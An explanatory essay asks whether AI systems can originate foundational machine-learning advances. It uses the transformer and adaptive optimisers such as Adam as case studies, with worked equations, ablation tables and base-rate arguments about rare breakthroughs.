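# Whether AI systems can produce foundational advances in machine learning research

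## What counts as a foundational advance in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program acquires its behaviour from data rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Most papers in the field improve on existing methods, but a few introduce a method that nearly everyone then adopts. Two examples, both produced by people, are the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models, and Adam, a rule for adjusting a network during training. Since about 2016, researchers have also built programs that search for new designs automatically. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that systems built on language models have written complete papers since 2024. Whether such systems can produce an idea of the transformer's kind is an open question, and it is hard to answer without defining that kind.

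### How training works and what it costs

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. The loss is a single number for how badly the model does on its training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gave little probability to the word that in fact came next. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

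$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and the formula above is the simplest such rule.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, which traditionally takes most of the computation, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers train it further, either on examples of good answers or through reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, which adjusts the model so that its outputs earn a higher reward.

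Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that training computation is proportional to the number of parameters active at each step times the number of steps. A model twice as large, trained for twice as many steps, therefore needs about four times as much computation.

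A scaling law is a curve, fitted to experiments, that relates this cost to the loss. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is training computation, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes (nobody can predict text perfectly), A sets the height of the curve and α how quickly it falls. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted curves of this sort to small language models, with E at 1.9. Scaling laws have predicted the effect of more computation well over limited ranges, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also point to cases where the simple ones break down. Anyone who reads a large-scale result off a small-scale curve is making a bet.

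### Putting a number on a gain

A few points on a benchmark, meaning a standard test, are hard to compare with a few points on another. Computation works better as a common currency. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. With invented numbers:

- The old method reaches a loss of 2.5 after 8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.
- The new method reaches a loss of 2.5 after 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so its gain is 8 ÷ 2 = 4.

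Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the measure for improvements that developers add to a model after its main training. They compare a smaller model that has the improvement with a larger model that lacks it, keeping the two as alike as possible in other respects. If the smaller model performs better and the larger one took ten times the computation to train, the gain is at least tenfold. The same idea can measure progress over years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 researchers could match the image-recognition accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less computation.

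A single factor can mislead, though, because the gain may depend on the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat it as a function f(C), where the new method with a budget of C/f(C) matches the old method with a budget of C. If two methods follow the scaling law with the same E and α but different coefficients, A for the old and A′ for the new, setting their losses equal gives a gain of (A/A′)^(1/α) at every budget. If the new method also has a larger exponent α′, the gain is scale-dependent and grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/α′), which a single small experiment cannot reveal. With α = 0.06 and α′ = 0.08, a budget 10,000 times larger multiplies the gain by ten, so a twofold gain in a small experiment would become a twentyfold gain at the larger scale.

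### Three tests, and how they disagree

A foundational advance is a new method or principle that brings a large gain, works across many tasks and becomes the base for later work. An incremental refinement improves an existing method without changing its principle. A contribution can meet some of the three criteria for a foundational advance but not others.

Gundlach and colleagues treat three small parts of current language models as standard: rotary encodings, which mark the position of each word; RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range; and SwiGLU, a non-linear function used inside each layer. They also ran ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to measure its contribution. In a small transformer, new position encodings and non-linear functions brought small gains, while changes to normalisation brought a larger one, still below a factor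 of 2. These parts therefore do well on breadth and later use but poorly on size. They count as refinements here because a model that reverts to the older parts is still a transformer.

DCGAN, a 2016 image generator by Radford, Metz and Chintala, is harder to classify. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) gave the paper an award for kickstarting image generation as a subfield, while acknowledging that the field has since moved to diffusion models, a different method. Later researchers pursued the goal that DCGAN had shown to be achievable, but dropped its method. Whether DCGAN is foundational therefore depends on whether a convincing demonstration counts as a "principle", which is a stretch but not absurd.

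Size is also a flawed test, because nobody has fixed a threshold for "large". A large total gain need not come from a large idea either. Genewein and colleagues attribute long-run gains of the kind that Hernandez and Brown measured mostly to many incremental changes, though how far that holds for language models is disputed. And some advances can't be usefully measured by how much computation they save, because earlier methods could not practically do the job. For example, the other paper that ICLR honoured, by Lillicrap and colleagues, introduced DDPG, an algorithm that let neural networks turn raw sensor data into continuous movements. According to ICLR, engineers previously had to design the inputs by hand or divide each motion into discrete steps, which led to an unmanageable number of combinations.

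### Five questions for every case

People can easily apply labels like these more generously to the side they favour. Asking the same questions about human and machine contributions partly corrects this bias.

1. What did people already know? Almost every idea has ancestors, and having them is no disqualification. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an analysis of almost 18 million papers in which the most cited ones joined conventional knowledge to an unusual pairing of earlier work. But a machine that finds a new setting for a known method has done less than one that finds the method.
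2. Who chose the problem? If people decided what to improve, how to score it and which designs a program could express, a good part of the invention may have happened before the program started.
3. Who produced the idea? This is separate from who wrote the code or ran the experiments, and published accounts often blur it.
4. At what scale did anyone test it? Because of scale-dependent gains, success in a small network may grow, vanish or reverse in a large one.
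5. What became of it? Other people may have adopted the method, replaced it, or ignored it.

### Late recognition and the base rate

Nobody can yet tell how much influence a recent idea will have. The main conferences, where most of the field's important papers appear, give "test of time" awards to papers that are ten years old. NeurIPS (2025), one of the largest, chose one paper from its 2015 programme, Faster R-CNN, which introduced a method for locating objects in pictures. Later papers had by then cited it more than 56,700 times. ICLR's two winners in 2026 dated from 2016, as did the reinforcement learning paper chosen by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026).

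The ten-year wait is a rule of the prizes, not a measurement of how long recognition takes, but the delay does change verdicts. An admirer of DCGAN in 2016 could not have known that diffusion models would displace its technique. Research agents (language models that use tools to propose, code, run and interpret experiments over many steps) have been writing papers for about two years, so it is too early to judge the lasting influence of nearly all their output. Automated architecture search has had roughly a decade, so there is much less reason to delay judging its influence.

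Foundational advances are also rare. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2015*, a catalogue of that year's conference, lists 403 papers, one of which won the award. If one in 403 is used as a crude rate for human work of conference standard, a hundred such papers would have about a 22% chance of including a winner, and finding none would be surprising at the usual 5% level only after about 1,200 papers. The rate is probably too low, since other papers may also have deserved the award. If five of the 403 were foundational, the 5% threshold would fall to about 240 papers, which is still far more than most human researchers write in a career.

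NeurIPS accepted 679 papers in 2017, the year of the transformer paper, according to the conference's *opening remarks*. In 2025 its main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). CVPR, a computer vision conference, accepted another 4,089 in 2026, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Researchers can earn respect for papers like these without producing an advance on the scale of the transformer.

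If AI systems have written no foundational paper in two years, that is weak evidence that they cannot, though the evidence may soon become stronger. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that their agents produced material for 45 potential papers within weeks, on subscriptions costing 800 dollars a month, and 27 runs of that size would pass the 1,200 mark. Simply adding up the runs would overstate the evidence, for two reasons. Most of that material has not been through review, whereas the 403 papers had. The drafts would also not be independent attempts, because they would come from copies of the same few models, and if those models share a blind spot, every draft will have it.

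Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, and that later models have often overcome such limits within months. This is a good reason to repeat old tests, but not to assume what the next result will be.

### Three claims that people confuse

Someone who says that AI can now do research may mean that it speeds up researchers, conducts research alone, or originates foundational ideas. People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

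The evidence for the claim about speed is strong. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark describes a task that Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, uses to test its models. They must make the training code of a small language model run as fast as possible on an ordinary processor. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This is impressive engineering, but faster code is not by itself a new principle of learning, and the models were working on a well-defined, scored task that someone else chose.

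Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment bears on whether AI can conduct research alone. They gave groups of agents a scope, which ranged from a narrow topic to a whole field, and access to the literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. They told the agents to make real, correct and useful progress without stopping. The agents worked in optimisation theory and the physical sciences, not in machine learning, and most of their claimed advances are of ordinary size. In one draft, the agents claim that N^(3/2) is the exact scale of the heat bath needed for one kind of physical system, where earlier work had shown that a bath of order N² was large enough. People set the scope, and the agents found the specific problem and the idea. It is not known whether the claim is correct, because the two researchers have checked only part of the agents' output. They found no major scientific error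 in that part.

They also argue that a breakthrough is the wrong standard, since most science advances by small, sound steps and universities and journals depend on those steps. This is a persuasive argument about when institutions have to change, but it leaves open whether a machine can originate a breakthrough.

Clark's impression is that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", though he thinks it may be able to automate its own development without them. He presents this as a judgement, not a measurement. He also thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. These three claims are consistent because they don't form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. For example, a model could suggest the key idea in a project where people chose the problem and ran every experiment. That would be strong evidence that AI can originate ideas, but almost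 no evidence that it can work alone.

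## The transformer

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a system for translation. Hardly anyone disputes that it is foundational, though most of its parts already existed. A standard of originality that the transformer would fail is therefore too strict for AI systems.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Before 2017, the leading language systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. At step t it computes the new state from the current word and the previous state:

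$$h_t = r(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, traces the design to Jeffrey Elman's work in 1990. Such networks are hard to train on long texts. To learn that word 1 matters at word 50, the network needs a training signal to travel back through 49 steps, each of which multiplies the signal by some factor. A factor of 0.9 leaves less than 1% of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow more than a hundredfold.

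In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy, the long short-term memory (LSTM). It adds a memory cell c, which in the form now usual changes like this:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here g is new content, and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The gate f sets how much old content stays, and i sets how much new content enters. If f stays at 0.99, about 61% of a stored value remains after 49 steps.

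But an LSTM still can't compute state 50 before state 49. Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and a chain of dependent steps leaves much of that capacity idle. Developers can process several sentences at once, but Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Attention Is All You Need* that memory limits how many, especially when the sentences are long.

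### Attention before the transformer

Neural translation systems of 2014 typically used two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and a decoder produced the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, since a sentence of 50 words had to fit into the same space as one of five. They kept the encoder's state for every source word and had the decoder compute a new summary before each output word i:

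$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

A small network scores how relevant each source word is to the next output word. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The system learns which words correspond as it learns to translate, without anyone labeling the matches. For example, when it translated "European Economic Area" into French, the highest weights fell on the English words in reverse order, matching French word order.

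On English-to-French translation, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with human translations. Longer training raised it to 28.45, still below the 33.30 of Moses, a conventional system without neural networks. The improvement was clearest on long sentences, as one would expect if the fixed-length vector was the problem. But the model still used recurrent networks, so each step could begin only after the previous one had finished.

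In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), Parikh, Täckström and colleagues did without recurrent layers for a narrower task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Bob is awake" follows from "Bob cannot sleep because of the thunder", and a program can find this out by matching "cannot sleep" with "awake". Their model passed each word vector through a small network, then scored every pair of words across the two sentences by a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It could score all the pairs in parallel.

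The model reached 86.3% accuracy with 382,000 parameters, matching an LSTM-based model with 3.4 million. An optional step, self-attention, compared the words of a sentence with each other and raised accuracy to 86.8%. Cheng and colleagues had already used self-attention inside an LSTM. The model's weakness was word order, which it represented only roughly, through the distance between words. For example, it did not classify a dog pulling a carriage as contradicting horses pulling the carriage with a dog aboard. It also only chose among three labels, which is much easier than writing a sentence.

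### How the transformer works

Vaswani and colleagues built a system that read and wrote whole sentences using attention, without recurrence or convolution (an operation that combines neighbouring words). The new step was to rely on self-attention alone, which, as far as they knew, no earlier model of that kind had done. Attention, dot-product scores, self-attention and the encoder-decoder split were all older, as were the residual connections and normalisation that make deep networks trainable.

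Each word starts as a vector of 512 numbers. The network multiplies it by learned matrices to get three more vectors. The query represents what the word needs from its context, the key is what other words' queries are matched against, and the value is the content that the word contributes. With the queries, keys and values of all words stacked into matrices Q, K and V, scaled dot-product attention is

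$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where d_k is the length of a key. Take the sentence "Anna sold the piano because it was out of tune". Suppose that the network is updating the vector for "it", that only three other words matter, and that d_k is 4. With invented numbers and the query (1, 1, 1, 1):

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
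|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| piano | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| Anna | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| sold | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (5, 5) |

The weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The output is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (5, 5) = (7.1, 2.9), so the new vector for "it" mostly carries information about the piano.

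Without the division by √d_k, the weights in the example would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and longer keys would concentrate the weight even more. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. The transformer used keys of length 64, which gives scores a standard deviation of 8. A word that scores 8 above another would get e⁸, or about 3,000, times its weight. Almost all the weight would land on one word, and the gradients through the softmax would nearly vanish. After scaling, the same gap gives a ratio of about 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues offered this explanation as a suspicion.

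One set of weights also gives each word only one mixture of its context, although interpreting "it" might require both the noun it stands for and the verb that follows. The transformer therefore runs eight attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and vectors of 64 numbers. It joins the eight results and multiplies them by another matrix. Because each head has an eighth of the full width, all eight together take about as much computation as one full-width head.

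The formula has no notion of order. If someone shuffles the words, each word still gets the same output, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look alike. To fix this, Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's starting vector:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

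Here pos is the word's position, d is 512, and i picks out a pair of entries, each pair with its own frequency ω. Because sin(ω(pos+k)) = sin(ω·pos)cos(ωk) + cos(ω·pos)sin(ωk), a shift by k words is the same linear operation anywhere in the sentence. "Attention Is All You Need" hypothesized that this would make relative distances easy to learn.

After each attention step, a small feed-forward network processes every word separately. The encoder and the decoder each have six such layers. In the decoder, a mask sets the weights of later words to zero, so each prediction depends only on words already produced.

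For a text of n words, each represented by d numbers, a self-attention layer needs on the order of n²d operations, while a recurrent layer needs on the order of nd². With d = 512, self-attention takes about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word text. At any length, self-attention also has the advantages that it connects any two words directly and that the number of steps that must run one after another doesn't grow with the text.

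### Translation scores and ablations

Vaswani and colleagues trained the transformer on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours, and the big model, with 213 million, took three and a half days.

On English to German, the big model scored 28.4 BLEU and the base model 27.3. The best earlier result was 26.36, from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. The best earlier single model scored 26.03 and took about 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train, six times as many as the base transformer. The compute-equivalent gain on that task was therefore at least six, although the FLOP figures are estimates from training time and chip speed.

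The English-to-French results were less one-sided. The base model scored 38.1, below several older systems. Vaswani and colleagues give the big model's score as 41.8 in the abstract and the results table but 41.0 in the text. Both figures are higher than the best earlier single model's 40.56, but only 41.8 is higher than the best ensemble's 41.29.

Their ablations changed the base model in one respect at a time and measured English-to-German quality on a development set:

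| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| 1 head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of length 16 instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| 2 layers instead of 6 | 23.7 |
| Feed-forward network twice as wide | 26.2 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Learned position vectors instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 |

In the table of model variants in "Attention Is All You Need", removing dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, hurt performance more than reducing the number of attention heads from eight to one. Encoding positions with sines and cosines worked almost exactly as well as letting the network learn them. No variant replaced attention with recurrence or removed position information altogether. The table therefore mostly measures the effects of secondary design choices, and the evidence for the central idea comes from comparisons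 with other groups' systems, which differed from the transformer in many ways at once.

### How the group worked and what it expected

Several of the authors described the work in interviews in 2024. Seven years after their success, they may have remembered the work as more orderly than it was, but their accounts include a good deal of luck and doubt.

Uszkoreit had been thinking about self-attention since about 2014, and he co-wrote the 2016 paper with Parikh and others. After its success, his collaborators began applying the method to Google's products, and he had to find others to take it further. His father, a computational linguist, was sceptical. Illia Polosukhin, who needed a fast way to answer search queries, joined him, followed by Ashish Vaswani. The three wrote a design document whose title included the words "for Various Tasks", so they were aiming beyond translation from the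 beginning.

According to Uszkoreit, the early versions only roughly matched LSTMs. Then Noam Shazeer overheard colleagues discussing the project as he walked down a corridor. He joined and wrote his own version of the code, which performed much better. Aidan Gomez, then an intern, remembers the following weeks as rapid trial and error. He says the group added and removed tricks in every combination and sometimes found that a puzzling result came from a forgotten mask.

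A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer with proposing scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position encoding. It credits Niki Parmar with building and testing "countless model variants".

The eight researchers behind the transformer had no settled view of how far the idea would go. Vaswani and colleagues ended the paper with plans for images, audio and video. They also tried the design on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. With 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, it scored 91.3, against 88.3 for an earlier recurrent model of the same general type and 91.7 for a specialised one. In *Transformer*, a blog post from that August, Uszkoreit (2017) called self-attention particularly well suited to understanding language. Shazeer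 went much further and proposed that Google replace its whole search index with a huge transformer. Łukasz Kaiser, another of the eight, thought this was ridiculous at the time.

### What refinement added

Researchers soon proposed dozens of improvements to the transformer, and most papers reported gains. Narang, Chung and colleagues re-implemented more than 40 of them in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their baseline was the 2017 design with small updates to its normalisation and position handling, and it had 223 million parameters. They pretrained each variant on the same web text, fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and separately trained it to translate. They held the training settings fixed and, where they could, kept either the parameter count or the computation about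 equal.

Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. The baseline's final loss was 1.838. Among the changes that helped with almost no extra computation, SwiGLU, now the standard non-linear function, lowered the loss to 1.789. RMSNorm lowered it to 1.821 and made training about 5% faster. SwiGLU builds on Swish, a function that an automated search picked out in 2017, so a small part of the modern transformer already comes partly from automated search.

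Larger gains came from mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the single feed-forward network with many and send each word through only a few. One version, the Switch Transformer, reached 1.758 with five times the parameters but hardly more computation. Shazeer and others had already used the method with LSTMs in early 2017, in the system that scored 26.03 on English-to-German translation.

One objection is that fixed settings favour the baseline, since people had tuned them for it. Narang and colleagues tested this by trying 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best still had a higher loss than the baseline at the same stage of training (2.265 against 2.182). They checked only one of more than 40 changes this way, so the test only partly answers the objection. They also argue that a useful improvement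 shouldn't depend on delicate tuning, which seems right for a change meant to become standard. A more awkward problem is that several of the successful changes came from the codebase in which they ran the tests.

Newer proposals have done little better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 of them in models of 1.2 billion parameters and scored each on 12 benchmarks. They measured noise with three baseline runs that differed only in their random numbers. Six changes appeared to help, six hurt and seven were indistinguishable from the baseline. With 19 tests, some changes will look good by luck, and only two improvements remained after correcting for this. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The remaining improvement, Softpick, which sets small attention weights to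 exactly zero, added 0.9 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues also found that replacing the softmax with separate sigmoid functions, so that the weights need not sum to 1, worsened the loss by only 2.4% but cut benchmark accuracy by 16 points. A program that judges designs by loss alone could miss such a drop. However, they trained on passages of just 1,024 tokens and didn't tune each method, which puts changes intended for long texts at a disadvantage.

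### What has survived, and what might replace it

The baseline model shows fairly well which changes to the 2017 transformer have lasted. It resembles Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and has only a decoder, because generating text one word at a time doesn't require a separate encoder. It uses SwiGLU and rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to position so that their dot product reflects the distance between words. It also uses grouped-query attention, in which 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, cutting the memory needed to store keys and values to a quarter. Many of the largest open models, such as DeepSeek-V3, add mixture-of-experts layers. All of these models still use the attention formula from 2017.

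The more serious challenge goes after the n² cost. Linear attention replaces the exponential of a query–key product with a plain product of transformed vectors, φ(q)·φ(k). The keys and values of all earlier words can then go into a single matrix, which the model updates at each word:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\,v_t^{T}$$

The work per word no longer grows with the length of the text. But S has a fixed size, so this is a recurrent network again, with a version of the bottleneck that Bahdanau and colleagues identified in 2014. The crucial difference from an LSTM is that developers can still train these designs in parallel.

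Hybrid models compromise between linear and full attention by using both. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both released in 2025, about three layers in four use linear attention and the rest use full attention. Models like these have changed the transformer more deeply than SwiGLU did, because they replace its central operation in most layers. They haven't displaced the transformer, since they keep its overall layout and still rely on full attention in the remaining layers.

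The leading companies don't publish the designs of their most capable models in detail, so it is unclear how widely they use such hybrids. Popescu-Belis wrote in March 2026 that the transformer had "essentially replaced all others" in language processing, but his essay is a general history and doesn't examine hybrids. According to NVIDIA, Gomez, one of the transformer's inventors, said at a panel in 2024 that the world needs something better than the transformer.

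### The five questions

Researchers already knew almost every part of the transformer, and by 2016 they knew that attention without recurrence could work on a small task. The transformer's originality lies in the bet that a full translation system could also work without recurrence. Uszkoreit's group kept working on the idea when it performed only as well as LSTMs. A search program that kept only designs with better scores might well have dropped it at that point.

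Vaswani and colleagues took their problem partly from existing research. Other researchers were also trying to eliminate sequential computation, and three of the systems that Vaswani and colleagues cite used convolutions to do so. The translation benchmarks were also standard. Using self-attention instead was the group's own decision, made despite some resistance.

Eight people developed the transformer together, and experiments shaped much of its final design. If their work counts as a foundational advance despite months of trial and error, an AI system's work shouldn't be ruled out for relying on trial and error.

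"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) tested the transformer only on translation and parsing, with models of up to 213 million parameters. Those results did not establish that its advantage would hold at a thousand times that size. OpenAI and others later used the GPT models to show that it did, so different researchers discovered part of what people now admire in the transformer.

Nearly the whole field adopted the transformer, but its contribution is harder to quantify. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better pretraining methods halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but that figure covers every improvement of the period, not just the transformer.

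## Adaptive optimisers

Unlike the transformer, which is a design for one kind of network, an optimiser is a rule that can train networks of almost any design. Vaswani and colleagues trained the transformer with Adam, an adaptive optimiser that two researchers had published in 2014. Adaptive optimisers set a separate step size for each parameter. They are still the most common choice for pretraining language models, as Khona, Vavre and colleagues note in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). Adam builds more on its predecessors than the transformer does, so it is a harder test of what counts as a new idea.

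### One step size for every parameter

Computing the gradient over all the training data would take too long, so developers estimate it at each step from a small random sample, called a batch. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent with this estimate, g, in place of the full gradient. It multiplies every entry of g by the same step size η, which works poorly when parameters have different scales. For example, the loss L = ½(100a² + b²) has two parameters and is lowest when both are zero. Its gradient is (100a, b), so each step multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, a moves further from zero at every step and training fails. If η is 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

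Momentum, which dates from the 1960s, helps by adding up past gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, m_t$$

With β = 0.9, a constant gradient accumulates to ten times its size, while one that changes sign at every step shrinks to about half. The slow parameter b therefore speeds up. But both parameters still share one η, and a large network has millions or billions of parameters whose scales nobody knows in advance.

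### From AdaGrad to Adam

Rare features make the problem worse. If a parameter matters only when an unusual word appears, its gradient is zero on nearly every batch, and it hardly moves even if the word is very informative. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, compared such features to needles in haystacks. Their method, AdaGrad, divides each parameter's gradient by a running total of that parameter's own past gradients:

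$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\alpha\, g_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{t} g_i^2}}$$

The squares, the root and the division apply to each parameter separately. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 1 at every step, and another has a gradient of 0 until step 100, when its gradient is also 1. The divisor at step 100 is √100 = 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, so the second moves ten times as far.

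However, the total can only grow, so after 10,000 steps the first parameter would move a hundredth as far per step as it did at the start, whether or not it had reached a good value. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, attribute AdaGrad's weaker results in deep learning to this decay, because most parameters of a deep network receive a gradient at every step.

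RMSProp replaces the total with a moving average that gradually forgets:

$$v_t = \beta\, v_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\alpha\, g_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

With β = 0.9, the average mostly reflects the last ten or twenty steps, so a parameter whose gradients become smaller gets larger steps again. Geoffrey Hinton presented the method in 2012 in lecture slides for an online course. He never published it as a paper, so later papers such as *Swing contract pricing* (2023) cite the slides.

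Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set out to combine the strengths of AdaGrad and RMSProp. They kept RMSProp's average of squared gradients, added a momentum-like average of the gradients themselves, and corrected both averages for starting at zero:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\alpha\, \hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

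Their suggested settings were α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. Here is the first step for two parameters whose gradients differ a hundredfold:

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | 10 | 0.1 |
| m = 0.1 × g | 1 | 0.01 |
| v = 0.001 × g² | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Corrected m̂ = m ÷ 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Corrected v̂ = v ÷ 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 |
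| m̂ ÷ √v̂ | 1 | 1 |
| Distance moved | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Both parameters move by 0.001, whereas SGD would have moved the first one a hundred times as far as the second. Without the correction, the ratio in the table would be 1 ÷ √0.1, and both parameters would move about three times too far. RMSProp has no correction, and with the same β₂ its first step would be about 32 times too large. Kingma and Ba found that leaving out the correction often made training diverge when β₂ was close to 1.

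The distances differ on later steps. If a parameter's gradient keeps its sign, the ratio stays near 1. If the sign keeps flipping, the positive and negative gradients cancel in m̂ and the parameter barely moves. α is roughly the furthest a parameter can move in one step, so a sensible value of α is fairly easy to guess.

Kingma and Ba first tested Adam in small experiments. When they trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Adam did about as well as SGD with momentum, and both learned faster than AdaGrad. When they classified film reviews, each of which contains only a few of the 10,000 words that the model tracks, AdaGrad beat momentum by a wide margin and Adam did about as well as AdaGrad. Matching the better method both times made Adam useful, because people seldom know beforehand which method suits a new problem. Kingma and Ba also found that Adam often did better than the alternatives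 in neural networks with more layers.

### The error in Adam's convergence proof

Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, those whose loss has no valleys other than the one that contains the best solution. The proof concerned regret, the total extra loss that the optimiser incurs compared with the best fixed setting θ* of the parameters:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t(\theta_t) - f_t(\theta^*)\right]$$

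They claimed that regret grows no faster than √T, in which case the average extra loss per step falls towards zero.

Reddi and colleagues found a one-parameter problem on which it does not fall. Let x lie between −1 and 1. At every third step the loss is Cx, where C is above 2, and at the other two steps it is −x. With C = 3, the three losses add up to 3x − 2x = x, so the best choice is x = −1. SGD moves x towards this value. In units of the step size, it changes x by −3, +1 and +1, a net change of −1.

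Reddi and colleagues used β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) = 0.1. With this value and no momentum, Adam's v settles into a cycle in which it equals 8.21 at the step with the large gradient, then 1.72 and 1.07 at the other two. Adam therefore moves x by −3/√8.21 = −1.05, then by +0.76 and +0.97. The net change is +0.68, so x ends up at +1, the worst point available. Adam scales down the large gradient more than the small ones because the large gradient raises v at its own step, and most of its contribution to v has decayed by the time the small gradients arrive.

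The proof had assumed that α/√v, the effective step size, never rises. This holds for AdaGrad, whose total only grows, but not for a moving average. The repair by Reddi and colleagues, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far:

$$\hat v_t = \max(\hat v_{t-1},\, v_t)$$

In the example, all three gradients then have the same divisor, √8.21, and x moves by −0.35 per cycle in the right direction.

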